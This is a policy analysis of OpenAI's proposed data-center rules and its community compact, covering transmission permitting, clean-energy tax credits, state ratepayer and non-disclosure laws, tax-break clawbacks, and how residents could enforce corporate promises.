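The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint proposes rules that would apply to every developer. Effingham and Pike counties each negotiated alone, and the next county OpenAI approaches will have to start over. State legislatures and utility commissions would write most of the rules, but the two most expensive requests are for Congress to speed up transmission line upgrades and increase tax incentives for clean electricity.

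These rules, such as state laws on deposits or secrecy, would also apply to OpenAI's partners SB Energy and Oracle, which made none of the compact's promises. The blueprint could therefore help people who live near the leased campuses that the compact leaves out, but only if the new laws cover projects already under way.

### How OpenAI's requests have changed since 2024

OpenAI wanted very different things two years earlier. In an infrastructure blueprint published eight days after the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI (2024) proposed "AI Economic Zones", where states would get incentives to approve projects faster. It also called for a National Transmission Highway Act, as ambitious as the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, and more small nuclear reactors based on the Navy's experience with submarines. It proposed a "North American Compact for AI", an economic bloc that could compete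 with China. OpenAI promised jobs, training and computing power for state universities, but the document does not mention household electricity bills, water use or noise.

The biggest change is who takes the risk. In 2024, OpenAI wanted the government to commit to buying energy so that investors would fund expensive power projects. If demand had fallen short, taxpayers would still have had to pay for the contracts. OpenAI now wants utility commissions to require financial security from developers, which would put more of the loss on companies like OpenAI. The two ideas are compatible, since one protects investors in power plants and the other protects a utility's customers, but they reflect very different political conditions.

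### Faster transmission

The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint repeats a 2024 request for more transmission. A high-voltage power line usually needs approval from every state it crosses, plus federal permits on public land, whereas an interstate gas pipeline needs one main approval, from FERC, the federal energy regulator. A state can refuse a power line because the power is going somewhere else. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for federal permission in 2008 and began construction in 2023. In 2005, Congress gave FERC a limited power to overrule states, and it strengthened that power in 2021, but developers have rarely asked FERC to use it.

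A shortage of power lines delays many projects that are ready to build. OpenAI's 2024 blueprint cites estimates that 700 gigawatts of solar power, 400 of storage and more than 200 of wind were waiting for grid connections. Together these exceed the country's existing capacity, which OpenAI (2025) put at 1,251 gigawatts. New lines could deliver less than these totals suggest, because developers abandon most projects in the queue and a solar farm averages only about a quarter of its maximum output over a year.

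The permitting bill that Congress sent to President Trump on December 1 would meet part of OpenAI's request by speeding up federal approvals. Some upgrades need few new permits, such as replacing old wires on existing towers with modern ones that can carry up to about twice as much power.

Other customers gain from a new line only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose a line costs $2 billion, or $200 million in its first year at the rates used earlier. It carries 1,000 megawatts from a region with cheap power to one with expensive power for 6,000 hours a year. Unless the line also replaces a power plant, its savings exceed that year's cost only if the price difference averages more than about $33 per megawatt-hour. Even then, people in the region with cheap power may pay more, because their power plants now have other buyers.

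Landowners along the route often object to new lines, as do states that would host the towers without using the power. Power plant owners in the expensive region may also object, because cheaper imports reduce their profits.

Building lines faster also does not determine who pays for them. If a grid operator spreads that $200 million across a region where one campus accounts for 1 percent of demand, the campus pays $2 million, even if the line was needed only because of the campus. State commissions can't fully correct this, because FERC approves how regions share transmission costs. Unless Congress also addressed cost-sharing, faster construction could raise the bills that OpenAI wants state commissions to protect from increases.

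### Tax incentives for clean electricity

The federal government has long subsidized wind and solar power through tax credits. The owner of a new plant can usually choose between a credit of about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour produced over ten years and a credit for 30 percent of the cost of building the plant. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 extended these credits to nearly any power plant that emits no greenhouse gases. In July 2025, a Republican Congress ended them early for wind and solar.

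| Type of project | Under the 2022 law | Since the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | Full credits if construction starts by 2033, possibly later | Only if construction began by July 4, 2026, or the plant opens by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and batteries | Full credits if construction starts by 2033, possibly later | Full credits if construction starts by 2033, then smaller ones until 2035 |

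The 2025 law also denies credits to projects that rely too heavily on Chinese components. OpenAI wants Congress to "restore and expand" the incentives, in EconoTimes' words. Restoring them would mainly help wind and solar farms that open in the 2030s, because projects that began construction just before the July 2026 deadline generally have until the end of 2030 to finish.

OpenAI's best argument for the credits is speed. A developer with a site and a grid connection can often build a solar farm in a year or two, while buyers of gas turbines may wait up to seven years. OpenAI has argued more broadly for new supply since before the backlash. In a letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) compared the 429 gigawatts of capacity that China added in 2024 with the 51 gigawatts added in the United States, and urged the country to add 100 gigawatts a year.

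New supply would also help with wholesale power prices, a problem the compact does not solve. Solar and wind farms have no fuel costs, so adding more of them tends to lower the wholesale price everyone pays.

But the credits would make taxpayers cover part of the cost of a campus's electricity. The 1,000-megawatt campus in the earlier example uses 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. If new solar and wind farms produced that much, credits of $30 per megawatt-hour would come to $237 million a year, half of the campus's annual energy bill of $473 million. Over ten years, the credits would total about $2.4 billion. They would go to the plants' owners, but competition would lead the owners to pass some of the money on to OpenAI through lower prices. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it paid its whole electricity bill, even though taxpayers had helped lower it.

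That policy is reasonable if the aim is to cut pollution or expand supply for everyone, since households would benefit from the same credits, but it is harder to defend as help for AI companies. The credits may also change little in the short run. OpenAI expects its largest project, the expansion in Pike County, to need new power plants, including natural gas plants, which get no clean electricity credit unless they capture their carbon.

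Delaware's governor signed a law in August that requires data centers to build clean energy to power themselves, according to Sierra Club's *Delaware Governor Signs First-of-its-Kind Bill* (2026). Requiring this instead of subsidizing it protects taxpayers but could send developers to other states.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January, and most of them want to restore the clean electricity credits. But Trump signed the 2025 law and has long opposed subsidies for wind and solar. Democrats could use a budget procedure to avoid a Senate filibuster, but Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

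Republican support looks unreliable. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect energy tax credits, but nearly all 21 later voted for the law that cut the credits. Cost is another obstacle, since Congress's tax analysts estimated that the 2025 cuts to clean energy and electric car credits would save about $500 billion over ten years. Congress therefore seems unlikely to restore the credits fully before 2029. A narrower deal could pass if Democrats attached it to a bill that Trump wanted.

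Democrats may also attach conditions, because they just campaigned against data centers. *A Plan for American Electricity Affordability* (Hughes, 2026) sets out proposals from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party. The plan combines immediate relief with investment in the power system and aims to save the average household about $900 over four years, or nearly $19 a month. A bill with that goal might restore the credits and also require data centers to pay more.

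Transmission has better prospects because some support for it crosses party lines. Michael Regan, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency under Joe Biden, and Neil Chatterjee, who chaired FERC under Trump, write in *We served opposing presidents, but we agree* (Regan, 2026) that the current handling of data centers is failing the country. The December permitting bill is stronger evidence of bipartisan support, because it passed a Republican Congress and Democrats will have their own reasons to connect more wind and solar power.

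### Who pays for the grid, and who connects first

OpenAI also wants state utility commissions to make large customers pay the costs they add and provide financial assurances. Besides the tariffs in Ohio, Georgia and Virginia, several states passed laws on this in 2026, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026).

| State | Data centers covered | Main protection |
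|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 150 megawatts or more | Data center pays its incremental cost, and its contract must benefit other customers |
| Florida | Large-scale | No data center costs for homes or small businesses |
| Oklahoma | 75 megawatts or more | Separate rates and terms of at least 10 years |
| South Dakota | 10 megawatts or more | Data center pays all its costs, including those left behind if it leaves |
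| Tennessee | All | Utility must find that data centers did not cause a rate increase before imposing it |

OpenAI asks governments to protect other customers, which only requires leaving them no worse off. Alabama's law goes further, and it also settles whether to use average or incremental cost, which the compact's wording leaves open. The blueprint would matter mainly in states with neither a law nor a large-load tariff, where commissions can often require deposits without new legislation. Other customers would gain the most, and developers with little cash or poor credit would have the most reason to object.

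Congress has also considered rules. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) described efforts in July to put similar protections into federal law. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reported that House leaders scheduled a floor vote in September on who pays for grid equipment such as substations.

OpenAI wants easier grid connections for flexible campuses and incentives for them to cut power use at busy times. Grid operators are already revising their connection rules on FERC's orders, so this request may not need a new law. OpenAI would gain directly, since it has already agreed to cut its power use in Georgia by up to 1,000 megawatts. A factory that can't safely stop its machines could object if flexible campuses moved ahead of it in the queue. Regulators could avoid this by letting a campus connect early only when it uses capacity that nobody else could use.

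States can also impose power cuts without offering anything in return. Delaware's legislature passed a bill that would make data centers the first to lose power in a blackout unless they generate their own, News From The States reported. That would protect households in an emergency, but the exemption could encourage developers to build gas plants.

### Limits on secrecy

OpenAI proposes that states limit non-disclosure agreements across the industry, with exceptions similar to its own. By late August, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to ban such agreements, but only Delaware's legislature had passed one, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Florida took a milder approach.

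| State | What the 2026 measure does | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Bans agreements that hide information about data centers of 100 megawatts or more | Passed the legislature in June |
| Florida | Makes development agreements public after 12 months | Enacted |
| Michigan | Bans agreements by state and local officials, with fines of up to $1,000 | In committee in summer |
| Ohio | Bans and voids agreements by local officials, with fines of up to $1,000 | In committee in summer |
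| Pennsylvania | Bans agreements as part of new rules for a sales tax exemption | In committee in summer |
| North Dakota | Voids agreements and blocks permits | Failed in September |

The Business Index's *Big Tech's Secret AI Data Center Deals Have Become a Political Liability* (2026) also mentions a Pennsylvania ban and a bipartisan bill in the US House.

North Dakota, where Harwood's mayor had signed an agreement with Applied Digital, considered one of the toughest bills. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill No. 2406* (2026) would have required a developer to declare, under penalty of perjury, that it had no banned agreement. A developer that broke the rule would have been ineligible for a permit, a rezoning or a tax break, which is a far stronger deterrent than the $1,000 penalty for the agency involved.

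The bill still let officials protect information that was already confidential under state law. This exception is narrower than OpenAI's, which also covers "proprietary or competitively sensitive" information. Erickson (2026) reported in *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* that Governor Kelly Armstrong, private industry and economic development groups opposed the bill. It failed in the state Senate two days later.

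Saxena explains that towns have their own reason to want secrecy, because it keeps nearby rival towns from learning which land a developer is considering. A statewide rule weakens this argument by making every town in the state equally open, though towns in other states could still offer confidentiality.

A law would also cover agreements that OpenAI's own promise doesn't. Saxena reports that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin involves two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants states to ban these agreements completely. In Virginia, 25 of 31 localities with an existing or planned data center had one, according to its *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*.

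### Tax breaks, reports and purchasing plans

OpenAI wants governments that offer tax incentives for data centers to publish the terms, set measurable commitments and include clawbacks, which recover benefits when a developer falls short. At least 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, by the North Dakota Legislative Council's count. Fourteen states exempt the electricity that qualifying data centers use from sales tax. National accounting standards require governments to report how much revenue they give up through tax abatements, but governments can usually combine the figures for many companies.

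If a county waived $100 million in taxes in return for 400 permanent jobs and the campus employed only 300 people, a proportional clawback would return $25 million. The county would recover nothing if the contract counted construction workers toward the 400 or measured only the developer's spending. So residents would need to see the target as well as the clawback before officials approved the deal.

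Taxpayers would gain from these rules, but a county might worry about losing a project to a neighbor that asked for less. OpenAI could support them without much sacrifice because they leave the tax breaks in place. Some lawmakers want to go further. Seven states, including Georgia and Michigan, have considered repealing their data center incentives entirely, and Delaware has barred data centers from job-creation tax credits, according to WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation*.

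Developers would also have to report their water use, energy use, noise and hiring. Current requirements vary by state and are often weak. Oklahoma's new law requires a large power user to notify the county and adjacent landowners within 60 days after it buys land, which is too late to influence the purchase. Texas Governor Greg Abbott has promised to seek annual reports on electricity and water. OpenAI's proposal would add noise and hiring to those topics. National reporting in a common format would let a town compare a developer's forecast with results elsewhere.

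The request to share purchasing plans early is the least controversial. A local electrical contractor that learns a year ahead what a campus will need has time to hire and train people. The benefit is limited because the most expensive purchases are chips and large electrical equipment, which local companies don't make. Developers may fear that detailed plans would reveal their schedule to rivals.

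### Would the rules hurt rivals or prevent stricter ones?

OpenAI argues that voluntary commitments need the support of federal, state and local rules. It has a practical reason to want such rules, because a developer that posts deposits and publishes noise studies bears costs that a less careful competitor avoids. When the competitor angers a town, the resulting ban applies to both developers.

The rules would not necessarily favor OpenAI over its largest rivals. Ohio's tariff requires less collateral from companies with strong credit ratings and plenty of cash, so a similar rule elsewhere would cost Microsoft or Google less than it would cost OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon have already said they no longer use non-disclosure agreements with local governments. Smaller developers would probably find the rules hardest to meet because they have less money and fewer staff to prepare reports.

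The concern about stricter rules is more serious, because a legislature that has just required deposits and annual reports may see less need to impose a moratorium or end tax breaks. That could be good if the new rules solved the problems behind those demands, but it would be bad if lawmakers adopted only the parts that cost developers little.

None of the reported blueprint proposals would override state or local rules on data centers. In its *Public policy agenda*, however, OpenAI supports having federal rules override state laws on the safety risks of the most advanced AI models once a comprehensive federal system is in place.

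A legislature or commission could adopt most of the blueprint's proposals. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* dismissed an earlier OpenAI policy paper as marketing, partly because some of its ideas gave governments nothing to do, but that criticism applies less to the blueprint.

### What the blueprint leaves out

The reported proposals omit measures that voters supported in November. They don't limit where developers can build, such as by setting a minimum distance from homes or schools, and they don't give residents a veto or provide for a pause in construction. Some states have protected local control. Florida's law lets communities reject large data centers, and South Dakota's prevents the state from overriding local bans.

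Some states also make developers negotiate with their neighbors. Nebraska requires data center owners to sign a community benefit agreement, a binding contract that commits a developer to local benefits. A Michigan bill would withhold building permits and grid connections until a local government had signed one. OpenAI's proposals on measurable commitments apply to developers that receive tax incentives, so a developer could avoid those terms by forgoing the incentives. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed agreements that local officials can use as models.

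The blueprint also offers no direct remedy for higher wholesale prices. In Delaware, proposed data centers could double the state's electricity use and raise wholesale energy prices by as much as 80 percent, according to an independent analysis cited by Spotlight Delaware (2026). Many of those projects may never open. If they do, making them pay for their own grid equipment would not prevent such an increase. More transmission and clean power could reduce it over several years. Requiring new supply to open at the same time as the campus would protect customers sooner.

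Clawbacks of tax breaks are the only penalties in the reported proposals, so a developer that accepted no tax break could exceed its published noise forecast every night and owe nothing under the blueprint. The town would need its own noise limit, with fines large enough to deter a company spending billions of dollars.

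## Who can hold OpenAI to its promises?

Residents probably can't enforce the National Community Compact in court. OpenAI published it alone, and the reported terms name no other party, no penalty for a breach and no outside body to decide whether a breach has occurred. OpenAI can also revise the compact without anyone's consent. A promise becomes binding when OpenAI, or whoever owns a campus, repeats it in a contract or permit that somebody else can enforce.

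The local compacts could hold OpenAI to its promises, but only if someone besides OpenAI signs them. Deutscher reports only that OpenAI will publish them. The "specific, public measures" that OpenAI promises in Ohio would not by themselves give a county the right to sue.

### Why a published promise is hard to enforce

A contract normally requires an exchange, and OpenAI asked for nothing in return for the compact. Under a rule called promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes enforce a clear one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A town that widened a road because OpenAI had promised to pay for it might have a case, but a homeowner who had merely expected a quieter campus probably would not.

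Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, tried this argument against General Motors in the early 1990s. The company had received tax abatements for its Willow Run plant after talking about the jobs it would provide, and then decided to move production to Texas. A trial judge ordered it to stay. The state's appeals court reversed the order in 1993, reasoning that companies seeking tax breaks routinely talk up jobs and that such talk is not a promise. Willow Run is in the same county as OpenAI's Saline Township campus. OpenAI's promise to pay the full cost of its electricity is firmer than anything the court found in that case, but its preference for low-water cooling is no firmer.

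The reported terms don't provide for an outside check on most of the annual updates, which OpenAI will write itself. The independent auditor it has promised in Georgia could report a broken promise but could not order the company to fix it. To judge the promise on electricity costs, the auditor would need to see the confidential contract with Georgia Power.

OpenAI's legal form doesn't help residents much either. It is a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University points out that the board decides how to weigh those interests and which benefits and harms to report. Under Delaware law, residents can't sue over that balance, and shareholders generally need at least 2 percent of the company to do so.

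The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the promises OpenAI made to them when it restructured in October 2025. But outsiders have trouble checking whether OpenAI is keeping even these promises. In a September review, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, saw early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit parent was not overseeing the company as closely as the agreements intended. It also found that much of the relevant information was not public.

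### Five ways to make a promise binding

| Method | Who can enforce it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Utility contract | The utility, supervised by the state commission | Minimum bills, exit fees, collateral, disconnection |
| Development agreement or zoning condition | The city or county, and sometimes neighbors | Fines, withheld permits, a court order |
| Community benefits agreement | The groups that signed it | Damages, a court order or an agreed penalty |
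| Incentive contract | The government that granted the tax break | Loss or repayment of the tax break |
| Consumer protection law | Federal and state officials, and some private plaintiffs | A court order, civil penalties, sometimes refunds |

A utility contract is the best way to enforce the electricity promises, because the utility already measures the power, sends the bill and holds the collateral. But households are not parties to the contract. If the utility renegotiates with its largest customer instead of suing, households can object only when the utility asks the commission to let it recover the shortfall from them.

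OpenAI also plans to agree with each utility on how much it will cut its power demand, how quickly and for how long. States may be able to insist on such terms. The Senate's version of the federal permitting bill would explicitly let them require data centers to limit their power use as a condition of grid service, as Geman reported in early November.

Promises about noise and water fit better in a development agreement or a zoning condition. A development agreement is a contract in which a local government typically guarantees a builder stable rules in return for commitments about the project. If the agreement sets a decibel limit, the county can refuse to let the next building open until the existing ones meet it, which is much faster than a lawsuit. Zoning conditions generally stay with the land, so they would still apply if OpenAI sold a campus and leased it back.

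The US Supreme Court requires the conditions that local governments attach to a building permit to be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A requirement for quieter fans is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than one for free school meals, although a developer can agree to both. A county can also impose conditions only when it has a decision to attach them to, such as a rezoning, and Effingham County had no rezoning to offer OpenAI.

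The county could have used its tax break for the same purpose. The discount averages $58 million a year, far more than it would usually cost to reduce fan noise. If a contract took away one year's discount for a serious breach, OpenAI would have a strong reason to comply. Pike County has more room to negotiate such a term because its deal is not yet binding.

The measure in Perry, Ohio, which passed with 87 percent of the vote, ties tax breaks to noise limits and financial guarantees, Gioino reports.

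An incentive contract still depends on officials who are willing to enforce it. In Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI*, a supporter of the Georgia project expects the project to support essential services and reduce pressure on homeowners. A county whose budget relies on a campus may hesitate to penalize its owner.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

Consumer protection law could apply to the compact even without a signed agreement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long used that power against companies that broke their published privacy policies. State attorneys general have similar powers.

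People living near a campus are not necessarily OpenAI's customers, and a promise about the future is not deceptive merely because the company later fails to keep it. An enforcer would usually have to show that OpenAI never intended to keep the promise, or that it misled people about whether it was doing so. A false annual report would be much easier to challenge as deceptive than a late one.

California's courts have allowed a case of this kind. The activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In 2002, the state's highest court ruled that such statements could count as advertising even though they did not describe the shoes. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. Since 2004, however, private plaintiffs suing under these laws have had to show that they lost money or property. A higher electricity bill might qualify,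 but a resident would have to prove that OpenAI's campus caused the increase.

Specific claims carry the most legal risk. OpenAI said in April that it expects the full cooling system in Abilene to use about as much water each year as four average households. If OpenAI repeated that figure after its own meter readings contradicted it, an attorney general would have a specific claim to investigate.

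### A benefits agreement that fell short in Brooklyn

The compact lacks the exchange found in a community benefits agreement, which gives local groups rights of their own. Those groups usually support the project, or agree not to fight it, in return for commitments on matters such as jobs and housing.

One of the best-known examples is Atlantic Yards, a plan for a basketball arena and 16 towers in Brooklyn. In 2005, the developer Forest City Ratner signed an agreement with eight local groups that promised job training, contracts for local businesses and 2,250 apartments at below-market rents. Some of the groups received money from the developer. The agreement also called for an independent monitor to check compliance, but the developer never hired one.

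The arena opened in 2012, but most of the housing had not been built. A different coalition, whose members had not signed the agreement, threatened to sue under fair-housing law. In 2014 it won a firm deadline of May 2025 in the developer's arrangement with New York State, with damages of $2,000 a month for each missing apartment. At the deadline, 876 apartments were missing, which should have meant damages of about $1.75 million a month. The state chose not to collect immediately because it was trying to bring in a new developer to finish the project.

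The original agreement failed partly because its signers had little independence and nobody monitored compliance. The later one set a deadline and a financial penalty for missing it, but enforcement still depended on a state agency that wanted the project to continue. OpenAI's host communities could easily end up relying on groups that lack independence too. Nonprofits in Effingham County can apply for grants from OpenAI's community fund, and a group hoping for a grant is poorly placed to sue the company. A stronger agreement would pay for a monitor in advance, let several independent groups enforce it, and bind any later owner of the campus.

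### What a guarantee from OpenAI is worth

Even a well-drafted contract is only useful if OpenAI can pay what it owes, and its commitments are very large relative to its income. Its 2025 agreement with Oracle alone was worth more than $300 billion over five years, according to Converge Digest, or more than $60 billion a year on average. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of that year. Altman's figures are a year old and predate the Ohio lease.

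Investors have covered much of the difference. Ebrahim reports that SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI in December 2025. That would pay Oracle for about eight months at $60 billion a year.

The security for one campus is small compared with these sums. In the earlier example, a utility could lose at most $1.2 billion, about a week of average payments to Oracle. OpenAI can probably afford to secure that much while investors keep funding it. But a utility needs the security most if investors stop, and by then OpenAI might also be failing to pay Oracle, its landlords and its lenders.

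Suppose that happens six years after the campus opens, when $960 million of the utility's equipment has yet to be paid for. In bankruptcy, a company can generally abandon a long-term contract and leave the other side with a claim for damages. Assume the utility recovers 20 cents on the dollar on its claim.

| Security held by the utility | Collected from security | Collected in bankruptcy | Still unpaid |
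|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own guarantee | None | $192 million | $768 million |
| $300 million letter of credit | $300 million | $132 million | $528 million |
| Letter of credit for the full balance | $960 million | None | None |

OpenAI's own guarantee would still help if a subsidiary failed but OpenAI did not. Octans GA LLC, OpenAI's affiliate in Effingham County, may own little beyond the project.

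A guarantee from a richer company could provide better protection. Nvidia is already supporting part of the Ohio project's credit, but a collapse in demand for AI would hurt Nvidia too. Microsoft has large businesses outside AI, but it would need a reason to guarantee a campus it does not use. A bank or an insurer is the more obvious choice, since it would charge a fee and examine OpenAI's finances before agreeing. If several banks refused or demanded full cash collateral, a utility would have a warning about the risk before it ordered any equipment.

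The federal government could also guarantee these costs, but that would move the risk from ratepayers to taxpayers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, raised the idea of a federal backstop for AI financing in November 2025 and quickly withdrew it. Altman then said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers.

### Reactions to the compact

Few consumer advocates, unions or utilities appear to have responded publicly to the compact itself. Some may be waiting for the local terms, which will matter more to them. Most early reactions have come from journalists and political strategists. On November 10, TechRadar's *OpenAI wants more data centers, but even ChatGPT might struggle to sell* called the new policy on non-disclosure agreements a notable change for the industry, but said OpenAI still faced stiff opposition.

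OpenAI's replies have focused on jobs and local influence. A spokesperson told Sataua that the company wants its campuses to support lasting jobs, "with communities having a say in how they're built". The statement does not address Brendan Steinhauser's prediction that residents will object to the sites whatever OpenAI calls them.

Chris Lehane acknowledged on LinkedIn that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control over their futures. If he is right about control, residents have good reason to want a signed agreement, because a promise that OpenAI can revise alone leaves control with the company.

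Some opponents want fewer data centers, regardless of the terms. On the day the compact appeared, more than 160 groups urged Congress to reject permitting reform and keep AI data centers off public land, according to *160+ Groups to Congress* (Gladstone, 2026), written for the environmental group Food & Water Watch. The groups were not responding to OpenAI, but their statement bears on the Pike County campus, which is partly on federal land. Congress passed its permitting bill less than four weeks later.

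### The next site

The best argument for taking the compact seriously is that OpenAI needs many more communities to agree to host its data centers. Gioino compares the compact to what mining and energy companies call a social license, meaning a community's continuing consent to a project. No official can grant it, but a company that loses it can expect stalled permits and lawsuits. OpenAI told her that the compact puts in writing several pledges it was already carrying out. Publishing them makes it easier for the next town to notice if OpenAI breaks one.

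Losing that consent can be expensive. After voters in Hubbard, Ohio, approved a ban by 76 percent to 24, the mayor said a proposed 300-megawatt project was dead. In Trenton, where Amazon is already building, 80 percent voted for a ban. At the earlier estimate of $685,000 an hour, a month's delay for 1,000 megawatts of computers that OpenAI has already bought would cost it about $500 million. Saving $20 million on noise barriers by breaking a promise would be foolish if it created even a small chance of such a delay.

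Reputational pressure works best on promises that people can see OpenAI keep or break. Residents of the next county would soon hear about a missing annual report or a noisy data center, but people might never notice a cost that a utility had spread over a million bills. OpenAI's reputation also depends partly on other developers, because residents who have had a bad experience with one may not trust another.

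The pressure on OpenAI to keep its promises also depends on the company wanting to build again. If demand for AI fell and OpenAI stopped expanding, it would have much less to lose by disappointing a town. It would also be more likely to close campuses early and leave utilities with equipment that hasn't been paid for, though a letter of credit would still pay out.
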